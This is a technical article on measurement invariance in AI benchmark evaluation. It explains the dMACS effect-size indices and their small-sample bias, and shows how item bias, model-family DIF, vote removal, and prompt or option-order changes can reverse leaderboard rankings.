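Ŷ_A(θ) is the expected score at trait level θ when the item works as it does for A, which in the linear model is τ_A + λ_Aθ. Ŷ_B(θ) is the same for B. Their difference reflects only the measurement failure, because the trait level is the same in both. Squaring the difference stops positive and negative values from cancelling. f_B, the distribution of the trait in the focal group B, gives more weight to trait levels that are common in that group. The square root returns the result to points on the item, and dividing by SD, the pooled standard deviation of the item's scores within the two groups, converts points to standard deviations.

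In the linear model there is no need to compute the integral numerically. *R/dmacs.R*, the code for the index in a package for the statistical language R, uses an expression that can be rearranged as

(Δτ + Δλ × κ)² + (Δλ)² × ψ,

where Δτ and Δλ are the differences in intercept and loading, and κ and ψ are the mean and variance of the trait in the focal group. The first term is the square of the average bias. The second measures how much the bias varies from one trait level to another, and it disappears when the loadings are equal.

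For item 4 of the running example, B's trait has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| | Variant 1 (higher intercept in B) | Variant 2 (lower loading in B) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, A minus B | −1.2 at every trait level | 0.5 × θ |
| Root mean square over B's trait distribution | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Item standard deviation in A and in B | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1.41 and 1.12 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.27 |
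| dMACS | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Nye and Drasgow pool by averaging the two standard deviations, weighted by group size. Gunn points out that this is unusual, because statisticians normally average the variances and then take the square root. Here both methods give 0.39 for variant 2.

The choice of trait distribution can matter much more. Gunn uses the focal group's distribution, whereas the help text of *R/dmacs.R* specifies the mean and standard deviation of the reference group. If A's trait mean in variant 2 were 2 instead of 0.2, dMACS would be 0.39 with B's distribution and 0.88 with A's. The item would be the same in both cases, but A's distribution gives more weight to high trait levels, where the two lines are further apart. A reported dMACS is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst names the group whose distribution it uses.

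### Signed and unsigned indices

dMACS squares the difference in expected scores, so it is never negative and doesn't show which group the item favours. Gunn therefore proposed a signed index, which averages this difference over the focal group without squaring it and divides by the focal group's standard deviation. In variant 1 the signed index is −0.85, which shows that the item favours B. In variant 2 it is exactly 0, because the item favours B's respondents below the trait mean and disfavours those above it by the same amounts.

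Gunn also defined an unsigned index, which averages the absolute differences, and intended the two indices to be used together. If both are near zero, the item works almost identically for both groups. If the loadings are equal across groups, the two indices are equal in size. When the signed index is much smaller than the unsigned one, the lines cross in the middle of the focal group, as they do in variant 2, where the unsigned index is 0.36.

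The signed index is the relevant one for a gap between averages, because its numerator is the item's contribution to the part of that gap caused by measurement. Neither index is much use for comparing changes or slopes, where the analyst needs the difference in loadings. For example, variant 1 has twice the dMACS of variant 2 but leaves comparisons of change intact, while variant 2 distorts them by an eighth.

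Gunn simulated two groups answering eight items to see how well the indices can be estimated. Five items worked identically in both groups, one had a lower loading in the second group, one had a lower intercept and one had both. The total sample was 300, 500 or 1,000 respondents, and Gunn simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 54 combinations of conditions.

The signed indices were unbiased in every condition. The unsigned ones, including dMACS, were too high for the item that worked identically in both groups, because they can't go below zero, so every chance difference shows up as apparent bias. They were also often too high when only the loading differed and the difference was small. Both errors shrank as the sample grew. As expected, when only the loading differed and the lines crossed at the second group's trait mean, the signed index stayed near zero however large the difference was.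 Across the simulated conditions, dMACS and Gunn's unsigned index correlated at 0.996, so there is little reason to report both. The signed and unsigned indices correlated at only 0.694.

The upward error would be serious with AI models as respondents, because there are so few of them. If an item from the running example works identically for both groups, and its intercept and loading are estimated separately in groups of 21 and 11 with known trait levels, the estimated dMACS averages about 0.33. That is nearly as high as the true value for the faulty item in variant 2. With 1,000 respondents per group, the average is 0.04. Estimates from small samples therefore need a correction for chance and a confidence interval. Software from Lai's group at the University of Southern California provides both by *bootstrapping*, or recalculating the index on many random resamples of the data.

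### From items to the composite score

Signed differences add up across items, and averaging divides their sum by the number of items. In variant 1, the bias of 1.2 points on item 4 therefore becomes a bias of 0.3 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, in the four-item average. This is much smaller than the item's dMACS of 0.85, but still large enough to put the wrong model ahead.

Unsigned indices don't add up in this way. When opposite biases of 1.2 on items 3 and 4 cancel, each item still has a dMACS of 0.85.

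Small biases in the same direction can be more harmful than their item indices suggest. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, each with a loading of 0.3 and a residual variance of 1, and B gets a bonus of 0.1 on every one. Each item has a dMACS of about 0.10. But averaging 100 items removes most of the noise and none of the bias. The standard deviation of the average is only 0.32, so the composite favours B by 0.32 standard deviations. Benchmarks contain many items that each say little about the trait, so this case is more worrying than a single bad item. (Detecting it also requires anchors from outside the benchmark.)

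A composite version of dMACS sums the items' intercepts and loadings and then applies the same formula. *R/dmacs.R* divides by the square root of the sum of the item variances, which leaves out the covariances between items. This gives 0.42 for variant 1, whereas dividing by the standard deviation of the total score gives 0.27.

Gunn describes another index, by Millsap and Olivera-Aguilar, for items with equal loadings. It divides the difference in intercepts by the observed difference in average scores. On item 4 in variant 1 this is −1.2/−1.0 = 1.2, so the bias is 120% of the observed gap and the true difference has the opposite sign. Millsap and Kim suggested that averages on an item can't be validly compared when the ratio is one half or more. The ratio is easy to explain to a reader who wants to know how much of a gap is real. It fails when the observed gap is close to zero, as it is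 in many leaderboard comparisons, and it turns negative when the bias and the observed gap have opposite signs.

### Size benchmarks

In a 2011 dissertation, *The development and validation of effect size measures*, Nye began using simulations to develop guidelines for judging these indices. In *How Big Are My Effects?*, Nye, Bradburn and colleagues (2019) reviewed past research, simulated data resembling it and used the resulting distributions of dMACS to propose limits. The simulations assumed that the anchor items were invariant, so the limits, which were not derived from AI benchmarks, describe how large dMACS tends to be in psychological studies under favourable conditions.

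Researchers use different cutoffs for dMACS. *Psychometric Validity of the Areas of Work Life Scale*, a study of teachers and health workers in Mexico, attributes cutoffs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 to Nye and colleagues. A study of a depression questionnaire among Puerto Rican workers uses 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70. A primer on invariance testing across cultures uses the conventional cutoffs for Cohen's d, the standardised difference between two means.

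| Source | Limits | Variant 1 (0.85) | Variant 2 (0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychometric Validity of the Areas of Work Life Scale (AWS)* | 0.40 small, 0.60 medium, 0.80 large | Large | Below small |
| *Review of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* | Below 0.20 trivial, below 0.40 moderate, above 0.70 large | Large | Moderate |
| *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* | 0.20 small, 0.50 medium, 0.80 large | Large | Small |

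The primer describes its limits as conventions with no direct practical meaning, and notes that much smaller values may matter when a test decides who gets a job. Gunn would use Cohen's limits only as a rough guide. Both cautions apply even more to leaderboards. In the running example, a "large" dMACS of 0.85 on one item out of 100 moves the average by 0.012 points, while the 100 "trivial" values of 0.10 above moved it by a third of a standard deviation. It is more useful to judge the bias against the gap that the analyst wants to interpret. A composite bias of 0.01 matters little if A leads by 0.2, but it could account for the whole lead if A is ahead by only 0.005.

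### Ordered categories and right-or-wrong items

When a judge gives marks in a few ordered categories, the expected score is not a straight line. The version of dMACS for such items replaces the line with the sum of the probabilities of reaching each mark above the lowest. For marks of 0, 1 and 2, the expected score is the probability of getting at least 1 plus the probability of getting 2.

Suppose an answer earns a 1 when a hidden continuous response passes −1, and a 2 when it passes 1 for model A but only 0 for model B. For both models, the loading and residual variance are 1, and the trait has mean 0 and variance 1. At trait level 0, B's expected mark is 0.34 higher than A's. The advantage is 0.14 at level 2, where both models usually get full marks, and 0.02 at level −2, where both rarely do. Averaged over B's trait distribution, dMACS is about 0.37. One lower threshold produces a bias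 that varies with ability, even though the loadings are equal.

A right-or-wrong item has only one threshold, and its expected score is the chance of a right answer. In a study of translated benchmarks, Dhar and colleagues measured how much the difficulty of such items shifted relative to English, in *logits*, the units of log-odds. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 1.14 logits on translated school mathematics problems and 1.50 logits on Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam.

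To convert a shift into a change in a model's chance of success, we subtract the shift from the model's log-odds of success on the English item and convert the result back to a probability.

| Chance in English | After becoming 1.14 logits harder | After becoming 1.50 logits harder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 18% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% |

A model with an even chance of success loses 26 or 32 percentage points, and a model that nearly always succeeds loses 9 or 14. Dhar and colleagues report an average change of about 22 points for models with an even chance, pooled over both benchmarks. Their figure is lower because very large shifts add few extra points. For example, shifts of 0.5 and 2.5 logits change the chance of success by 12 and 42 points, an average of 27, while a single shift of 1.5 logits, the average of the two, changes it by 32.

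Expressing a shift as dMACS also requires knowing how widely ability varies. If ability in both languages is normally distributed around the English item's difficulty with a standard deviation of 1 logit, a shift of 1.14 logits gives a dMACS of about 0.48.

Statistical significance and the size of the shift also diverged in these data. The test flagged 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items, although the average shift was larger on Global MMLU. This can happen because whether an item is flagged depends partly on how precisely its shift is estimated. Among flagged items, the average change was about 38 points.

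These figures concern languages, not model families, and the models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They also cover only differences in difficulty. Dhar and colleagues could not test for differences in discrimination because they found no set of items whose discrimination was stable enough to serve as anchors. dMACS combines both kinds of difference, so their results are not enough to compute it in full.

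### More than two groups

Computing dMACS for every pair of models on a leaderboard is unwieldy, since 20 models make 190 pairs for each item. Lai, Zhang and colleagues, in *A New Effect Size Statistic for Measurement Non-Invariance*, propose fMACS, which compares each group's expected score with the average expected score of all the groups. It squares these differences, averages them over groups and trait levels, divides by the item's variance and takes the square root. For two groups of equal size, fMACS is half of dMACS, so item 4 in variant 1 has an fMACS of 0.42. Lai and colleagues treat values below 0.10 as negligible.

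One study applied fMACS to 1,148 American undergraduates who answered 15 items about the place of alcohol in college life. The students were divided into six groups by two genders and three ethnicities. Eight items had unequal intercepts, with fMACS between 0.06 and 0.15. The index can also be calculated separately for each source of bias. The item with the highest overall value, 0.15, had values of 0.04 for gender, 0.07 for ethnicity and 0.07 for the interaction between them. A similar analysis of AI models could separate bias associated with the developer from bias associated with the harness, if each developer's models ran under several harnesses.

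An average over groups can hide a problem that affects only one of them. Suppose 100 equally sized groups answer item 4 and the judge favours only B, by 1.2 points. The item's fMACS is 0.08, which counts as negligible, although B still gains the full 1.2 points. For a leaderboard, it is safer to compare each model with the rest and report the largest bias as well as the average.

### Changed decisions

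Evaluators sometimes use a score to decide whether a model passes. In 2004 Millsap and Kwok proposed judging a failure of invariance by how it changes such decisions, and Lai and Zhang later extended the approach to tests that measure several traits. The analyst uses the estimated parameters to calculate which models would pass and which should pass, with and without the bias.

Now suppose developer B's models have trait levels with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A buyer accepts a model if its four-item average is at least 6, the expected score at trait level 1 on a fair test. A model deserves to pass if its trait level is at least 1, which is true of 15.9% of B's models.

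| | Fair test | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's models that pass | 18.6% | 26.6% | 16.1% |
| Deserving models that pass | 78% | 90% | 69% |
| Undeserving models that pass | 7% | 15% | 6% |
| Passing models that deserve to | 67% | 54% | 68% |

Even the fair test misclassifies some models, because four items are noisy. Variant 1 doubles the chance that an undeserving model passes, which would be the main worry if the test were a safety check. Variant 2 makes deserving models fail more often, even though its signed index is 0. This happens because the cut-off lies above B's trait mean, where the item is biased against B.

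The figures depend on the cut-off and on how serious each mistake is, so they don't replace dMACS as a general description of an item. But a buyer or regulator can judge them without knowing psychometrics. As Gunn notes, Millsap and Kwok held that the purpose of a measure determines how much noninvariance is tolerable.

### What dMACS requires of data on AI models

No published study appears to have applied dMACS to AI models. To do so, an analyst would need each group's loadings and intercepts on a common scale, the focal group's trait mean and variance, and the items' standard deviations. Estimating all of these requires enough respondents who differ in the trait. If the items measure more than one trait, the analyst also needs a more complicated formula.

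dMACS can be misleading when its denominator is the standard deviation across repeated runs of each model. If the judge causes a 0.1-point difference between two models' marks, and each model's marks have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, dMACS is 1.0. That is a "large" bias by every benchmark, though a tenth of a point may not matter. If a model gives the same answer every time, its standard deviation is zero. In such cases the numerator alone, in marks or percentage points, is more informative.

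A raw difference between average answers, such as the language shifts in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, can't replace dMACS because it doesn't adjust for the trait. But that study also checks whether an item fails to get a scorable answer more often in one language, which dMACS doesn't measure. If model B refuses the hardest tasks and the analyst drops the refusals, the remaining scores can have a dMACS of zero and still overstate B's performance.

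The greatest difficulty is finding valid anchors. In variant 1, anchoring on items 1 to 3 gives item 4 a dMACS of 0.85 and the others 0. Anchoring on item 4 gives item 4 a dMACS of 0 and the other three 0.85 each. The analyst would then conclude that the test favours A by 0.9 points on average, when it really favours B by 0.3. The analyst couldn't detect this mistake from the size of the index. Gunn cites a simulation in which an automatic search chose a valid anchor 99.4% of the time, but four of the six items in that simulation were valid.

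AI questionnaires may contain no valid anchors. Meyer and colleagues found that models differ mainly in a bias towards one end of the answer scale. Suppose B's bias is 0.5 points higher than A's and each item has a standard deviation of 1. After reverse-scoring, the bias raises B's scores relative to A's by 0.5 on forward-keyed items and lowers them by 0.5 on reverse-keyed items, so every item has a true dMACS of 0.5. An analyst who anchors on the forward-keyed items gets 0 for them and 1.0 for the reverse-keyed ones. Anchoring on the reverse-keyed items swaps these values. If the questionnaire has both kinds of item, the analyst can estimate the response bias separately, as Meyer and colleagues do, and remove it before looking for items that still work differently for the two models.

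## When a ranking survives

A buyer choosing between two models may only need to know which is better. Measurement bias can make the size of the gap between their average scores meaningless without changing their order. The gap combines the real difference in the trait with a difference caused by bias. The order is correct if the bias favours the better model, or if it favours the worse model by less than the real difference. The analyst can't observe these two parts separately, so they need some other reason to trust the order.

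### A lead larger than the bias

One reason a ranking can survive is that the lead is larger than the largest possible bias in the composite score. In variant 1 of the running example, the judge's bonus on item 4 adds 0.3 to B's average, and B leads by 0.1. An analyst who knows only that the bias is at most 0.3 in either direction can conclude that the true difference is between a lead of 0.4 for B and a lead of 0.2 for A, so B's observed lead doesn't show which model is higher on the trait. If B led by 0.5, at least 0.2 of that lead would have to come from the trait, and B would still rank first.

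When items are scored right or wrong, an analyst can sometimes limit how much the affected items could add to a model's lead by counting them. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions may have leaked into model A's training data. Even if A got all 30 right and model B got all 30 wrong, they would account for only 3 percentage points of A's lead. A is therefore still ahead on the other 970 questions if it leads by 4 points, but may not be if it leads by 2. This argument needs no statistical model, but it covers only the leak. A full limit would also have to cover the prompt format and the agent software, either of which can reverse a ranking by itself.

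On a leaderboard, the same reasoning usually gives each model a range of possible ranks. Suppose 20 models are evenly spaced between average scores of 5.0 and 7.0, and each average could be wrong by up to 0.15 in either direction. The gap between two models could then be wrong by up to 0.3, while neighbours are about 0.1 apart. The order of two models is safe if they are at least three places apart, but not if they are closer.

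### Bias that both models share

Even a large bias leaves the order of two models unchanged if it is the same for both. If the judge also gave A the 1.2 bonus on item 4, A would average 5.5 and B 5.3, and A would lead by the correct 0.2. An equal bias is more plausible for two models trained from the same base and tested with the same harness than for models from different developers.

Two models are less likely to have the same bias when the bias depends on the trait level. In variant 2, where B has the lower loading on item 4, A averages 5 + θ at trait level θ, and B averages 5 + 0.875θ. If the two models are equally able, A therefore scores higher when θ is positive and B scores higher when θ is negative.

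| Trait level of both models | A's average | B's average | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.00 | 3.25 | B, by 0.25 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Neither |
| 2 | 7.00 | 6.75 | A, by 0.25 |

Unequal loadings can also make the better model score lower. If A's trait level is 1.0 and B's is 1.2, A averages 6.0 and B 6.05, so the scores rank them correctly. If both models then improve by one unit, A averages 7.0 and B about 6.93. B's trait level is still 0.2 higher, but A now has the higher average. Therefore, if an analyst calculates a limit on the bias for weak models, it may not hold for strong ones.

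### A lead on every item

Suppose model A has a higher expected score than model B on every item. Then A also has a higher expected average score under any selection or positive weighting of those items, because an average of positive gaps is positive.

A lead on every item could still come from bias, since a judge who adds half a point to all of B's marks puts B ahead on every item of the running example. But that lead is misleading only if every item is biased towards the leader. If at least one item works identically for both models, the leader really has more of the trait. The analyst doesn't have to know which item that is, so this is a weaker assumption than naming a particular anchor. The converse doesn't hold, since a better model can trail on some items, as A does on item 4 in variant 1.

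On right-or-wrong items, one AI model leads another if it has a higher chance of success, which usually takes repeated runs to estimate. Standard item response models assume that the more able AI model has this lead on every item, as Luo and colleagues point out for the model in which each item has its own discrimination. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, note that a similar model for whole benchmarks forces AI models into the same order on every benchmark. If two AI models reliably swap places from task to task, a single trait measured by invariant items can't explain their scores, and their overall order depends on the mix of tasks.

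### Opposite strengths behind similar totals

Such swaps are easy to find in the results that Luo and colleagues analysed, which come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Of the 5,761 questions, a version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 right and a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 3,239, a difference of only 14. But on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right, Phi on 1,086 and DeepSeek on 1,072.

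These differences depend on the task. Phi scored 92.0% and DeepSeek 56.0% on questions about adjective order, but Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6% on questions about geometric shapes. With 250 questions per task, the standard error of each gap is about 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Adding enough geometry questions would put DeepSeek ahead overall.

The ranking of two models on the Web of Lies task depends on how many questions have each correct answer. The correct answer is "Yes" for 122 questions and "No" for 128. BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Hebrew-Gemma therefore wins by 51.2% to 48.8%, but it would lose by the same margin if the two question counts were swapped. The records don't include the models' answers, but these are exactly the results they would get if BgGPT always answered "Yes"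 and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No".

Luo and colleagues found the pattern by drawing a map of models and items. Their statistical model is

log-odds of a right answer = model's overall level + item's easiness − distance between model and item.

Two models with the same overall level can thus be close to different items on the map. In several tasks, items with the same correct answer clustered there. The researchers then added a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse when a particular answer is correct. With all other estimates held fixed, leaving this term out of the scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th among the 1,348 models and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

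The ranking without the term isn't necessarily more accurate, because questions with different answers may also need different skills, and the term would then remove some real ability from the ranking. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues estimated a similar term for answer labels and left it out of the ranking. Agreement with a ranking based on the text of the options then fell from 0.98 to 0.88. They conclude that preferring one ranking requires a stated target, such as performance under the protocol the model will face in use.

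Rankings that combine whole benchmarks also depend on which benchmarks are included. Lin and Lin studied 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and added copies of benchmarks already on the list. The copies contained no new information, but when all benchmarks were weighted equally, they moved models by an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places.

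### Near ties between model families

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how often the order of two models changes when a benchmark keeps only the items that work most alike across model families. They used answers to MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, and the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The models came from the open-weight families Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

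Many of these models are modified versions that outside developers have uploaded. To avoid choosing items on the same models that they would rank, Zheng and Yang divided the uploaders, whom they call owners, into two halves. In one half, they estimated each model's abilities from its pattern of answers, without using family labels. They allowed many dimensions of ability, from 8 to 128 depending on the benchmark. Then they fitted

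log-odds of a right answer = ability term + item's easiness + family effect.

A family effect is a family's advantage or disadvantage on an item after adjusting for ability. An item's DIF score is the difference between its largest and smallest family effects. Within each subject and difficulty band, the researchers kept the half of the items with the lowest DIF scores and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's original mix. They scored the models from the other half of owners on these items, then repeated the procedure with the two halves of owners swapped.

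Any shortened test reorders some models by chance, so as a control Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each subject and difficulty band. They defined a near tie as two models from different owners and families whose scores on the full benchmark differ by at most one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Kendall's tau, full against low-DIF | Near ties | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Excess in points |
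|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.9 means that about 5% of pairs are in opposite orders. Ranking models on the low-DIF items barely changed the overall rankings, but in four benchmarks it reversed 30.9% to 47.1% of near ties, far more than ranking them on random items did. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than a point was almost useless for predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF items. Most pairs in a large set of models are far apart, so a high correlation between two rankings is poor evidence about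 the order of models with similar scores.

A gap of more than one percentage point doesn't guarantee that a ranking will survive either. Among all MMLU-Pro pairs within five points of each other, low-DIF items reversed the order of 23.6%, compared with 4.5% for random items. These pairs include the near ties, so the rate must be lower for gaps close to five points, but low-DIF items still reverse more pairs than random items do at gaps above one point.

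WinoGrande shows that differential item functioning (DIF) need not affect how models rank. Its family effects were reproducible, with a median correlation of 0.465 between the two halves of owners, but removing the items with the most DIF reversed no more near ties between models than removing items at random did.

The excess in the other benchmarks persisted when Zheng and Yang matched the random subsets on how well their items separate strong models from weak ones. It also persisted when they changed which models they included, for example by leaving out one family at a time. But a different method of estimating ability reduced the excess from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard.

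Differences between families don't explain all of the excess reversals. Near ties between models of the same family also reversed about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones. The excess for pairs from different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. Choosing low-DIF items evidently changes the test in ways that also reorder models within a family.

No model family gained on every benchmark. For the same Gemma models, using the low-DIF items raised the average score by 2.04 points on MMLU but lowered it by 0.51 points on HellaSwag. The study therefore does not support a general correction in favour of one family.

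Zheng and Yang do not claim that the low-DIF ranking is the correct one, or that anyone should delete the other items. The adjustment for ability may be incomplete, so what looks like DIF may be a real difference in skill between families. They tried to separate the two explanations by replacing low-DIF items with others of similar difficulty that draw on a similar mix of abilities. Under a strict definition of "similar", replacements existed for less than 0.3% of the low-DIF scoring weight in MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, so the test was uninformative.

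The researchers also acknowledge that family labels based on model names may mix up architecture, training data and uploaders' habits. All the answers came from one collection, and MMLU and MMLU-Pro share content, so results on the two benchmarks do not independently confirm each other. When two language models labelled the content of high-DIF and low-DIF items, no type of question explained the difference. The percentages may not apply to closed models, which the study did not include. The study does establish that the order of many nearly tied models depends on which items the benchmark contains.

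### Country rankings in PISA

Educational researchers had a similar dispute about PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen reanalysed the 2006 reading results and found very strong evidence of DIF between countries. They also ranked countries on different groups of reading questions and simulated how much the ranks would vary by chance if the questions worked the same way everywhere. They concluded that the evidence did not support PISA's claim that its rankings were robust. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used?* (2019) reports their claim that using PISA to compare countries was "meaningless".

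A defence of PISA in TES, a British education magazine, argued that the choice of questions does not affect measures of country performance. ScienceGuide's *Rankings en verschillen* (2013) carried a reply that called it nonsense to expect students in different countries to perform equally on each question. But invariance requires this only of students with equal ability.

DIF in PISA seems hard to deny. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* applied a newer method to 19 science questions from the 2018 survey, answered by 6,319 students in ten countries and economies. Every question showed some DIF, and for most questions the ten places fell into three to six groups, with the question working differently from one group to another.

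Yet Jerrim, Parker and colleagues (2018) found that letting the difficulty and discrimination of questions vary between countries made little difference to country-level results. Both findings can be true if DIF on different questions largely cancels out, or if the countries' scores are far enough apart. But even a model with separate item parameters for each country can't detect a bias that all the questions share.

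PISA gives each country a range of ranks instead of a single rank (reply in ScienceGuide). This is a sensible way to report near ties, provided the range includes uncertainty from the choice of questions as well as from the sampling of students.

### Sampling fragility

A close order can also be fragile for a reason unrelated to invariance, which is that it depends on a few observations. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

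1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))),

where θ is a model's score. Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes that helped the leader most, and recalculated the scores.

Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the experts probably explain the difference. Rankings outside AI can also depend on a few results. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a ranking of NBA teams.

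This is a worst-case test. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The test also doesn't check for invariance, because it takes the prompts and the voters' tastes as given. If voters prefer long answers regardless of quality, a wordy model can have a lead that would survive the removal of any small set of votes.

Rankings can also change with the choice of benchmark items. In Zheng and Yang's random subsets, 34.7% of near ties reversed on WinoGrande, which has 1,267 items, compared with 11.4% on HellaSwag, which has 10,042. Adding items from the same source would make the order on WinoGrande more stable, but it would not remove any bias in that source.

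A ranking can pass a sampling test and still be wrong, as in Variant 1, where A is the better model but B leads by 0.1. With 10,000 runs of each model, that lead is more than six times its standard error. If an analyst removes the 1% of runs that help B most, namely A's lowest averages and B's highest, B still leads by about 0.04.

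## Rank reversals caused by prompt format and scoring method

Two models can also swap places when the questions stay the same and only the protocol changes. Suppose an evaluator rewords the instructions. The effect on scores has two parts, a shift common to all models and a further shift specific to each one:

score of model m under protocol p = m's average over protocols + common shift of p + specific shift of m under p.

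A shift in score that two models share doesn't change their order, so only shifts specific to each model can reverse it. If A leads B by 70% to 67% and new instructions lower A's score by 6 points and B's by 2, B then leads by 65% to 64%. Making every item equally harder lowers strong models' scores by fewer points, but that doesn't change the order either if a single trait explains the scores.

A large prompt effect does not by itself show that rankings are unreliable. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, in opposite directions for different types of task. If these changes were the same for every model, the rankings would stay the same.

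### Option order and labels

On a multiple-choice test, a model that favours one position or letter gains or loses points depending on where the right answers are, much as the mix of "Yes" and "No" answers decided the ranking on Web of Lies. Models favour different positions, so the effect differs between models and can reverse their ranking.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 open models on MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option questions. In one experiment they put the right answer in the same position in every question. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the models.

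| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama2-70b | 65.4 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

Llama2-7b rises from last place to first when the right answer is always A, and Llama2-7b-chat rises from 10th place to 2nd when it is always B. Alzahrani and colleagues give eight places as the largest move, but Llama2-7b's move in the same results is larger.

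These figures demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure the error in a real leaderboard, because a real benchmark wouldn't have A as the answer to every question. MMLU spreads the correct answers across positions, so the models' biases largely cancel out. Averaging each model's four scores gives the original ranking of the 11 models, except that Mistral-7b and Llama2-70b-chat, which were 1.6 points apart, swap places.

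Shuffling the options is a more realistic change. The researchers did this in three subjects, after checking by hand for options such as "all of the above". Yi-6b fell from 3rd place to 9th, and Llama2-13b-chat rose from 9th to 5th. Chance probably contributed to these moves, because the three subjects together have only about 300 questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 3 points. Most of the models also scored below 40%, and guessing alone would give about 25%.

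Changing the answer labels can also change the rankings. Replacing the letters A to D with other symbols lowered every model's accuracy, but by different amounts, and with rare symbols Yi-6b fell from 3rd place to 7th or 8th. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a model this sensitive to format may have overfitted to the style of the benchmark. They couldn't check because Yi-6b's developer has not published the training data.

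### Instruction wording and solved examples

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues studied the wording of instructions in *State of What Art?* (2024). They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty versions by hand, which left about 240 paraphrases per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. For 14 more tasks, they used paraphrases written by people. The main study tested 16 open models, but only the 11 largest were tested on the harder of the two benchmarks with generated paraphrases.

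Kendall's W measures agreement between the rankings produced by different instructions. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every instruction and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten tasks from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. On one of the BIG-bench Hard tasks, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another with the same meaning.

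Some shifts were clearly specific to the model. One LMENTRY task is to write a word that excludes a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL by 46, although the two models belong to the same family. The accuracies that Mizrahi and colleagues report for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one item per letter of the alphabet. A single accuracy would then have a standard error of up to 10 points. Chance is unlikely to explain average shifts this large, but it could easily reorder models with similar scores.

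Other edits left the rankings almost intact. Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the instructions and, in another test, ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". Scoring may be one reason for the contrast. In their main setup, the software compared the probabilities a model gave to four letters, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues had models write an answer and a program check it. Wording can change how a model phrases its answer, and the program may then reject a correct one. The higher agreement on BIG-bench Hard, where every instruction included an example of the answer format, fits this explanation. This evidence is only suggestive, since the tasks and models also differed.

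Solved examples in a prompt can affect models similarly or unequally. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the usual examples with trivial ones or with questions from other subjects, which changed accuracy slightly and barely affected the rankings. The position of the right answers in the examples affected Llama-2-7b more than Yi-6B. On the three hand-checked subjects, Llama-2-7b scored 22% when the right answer to all five examples was A and 34% when it was D, while Yi-6B stayed between 36% and 39% wherever the right answers were. An evaluator can avoid this problem by varying the position of the right answer across the examples.

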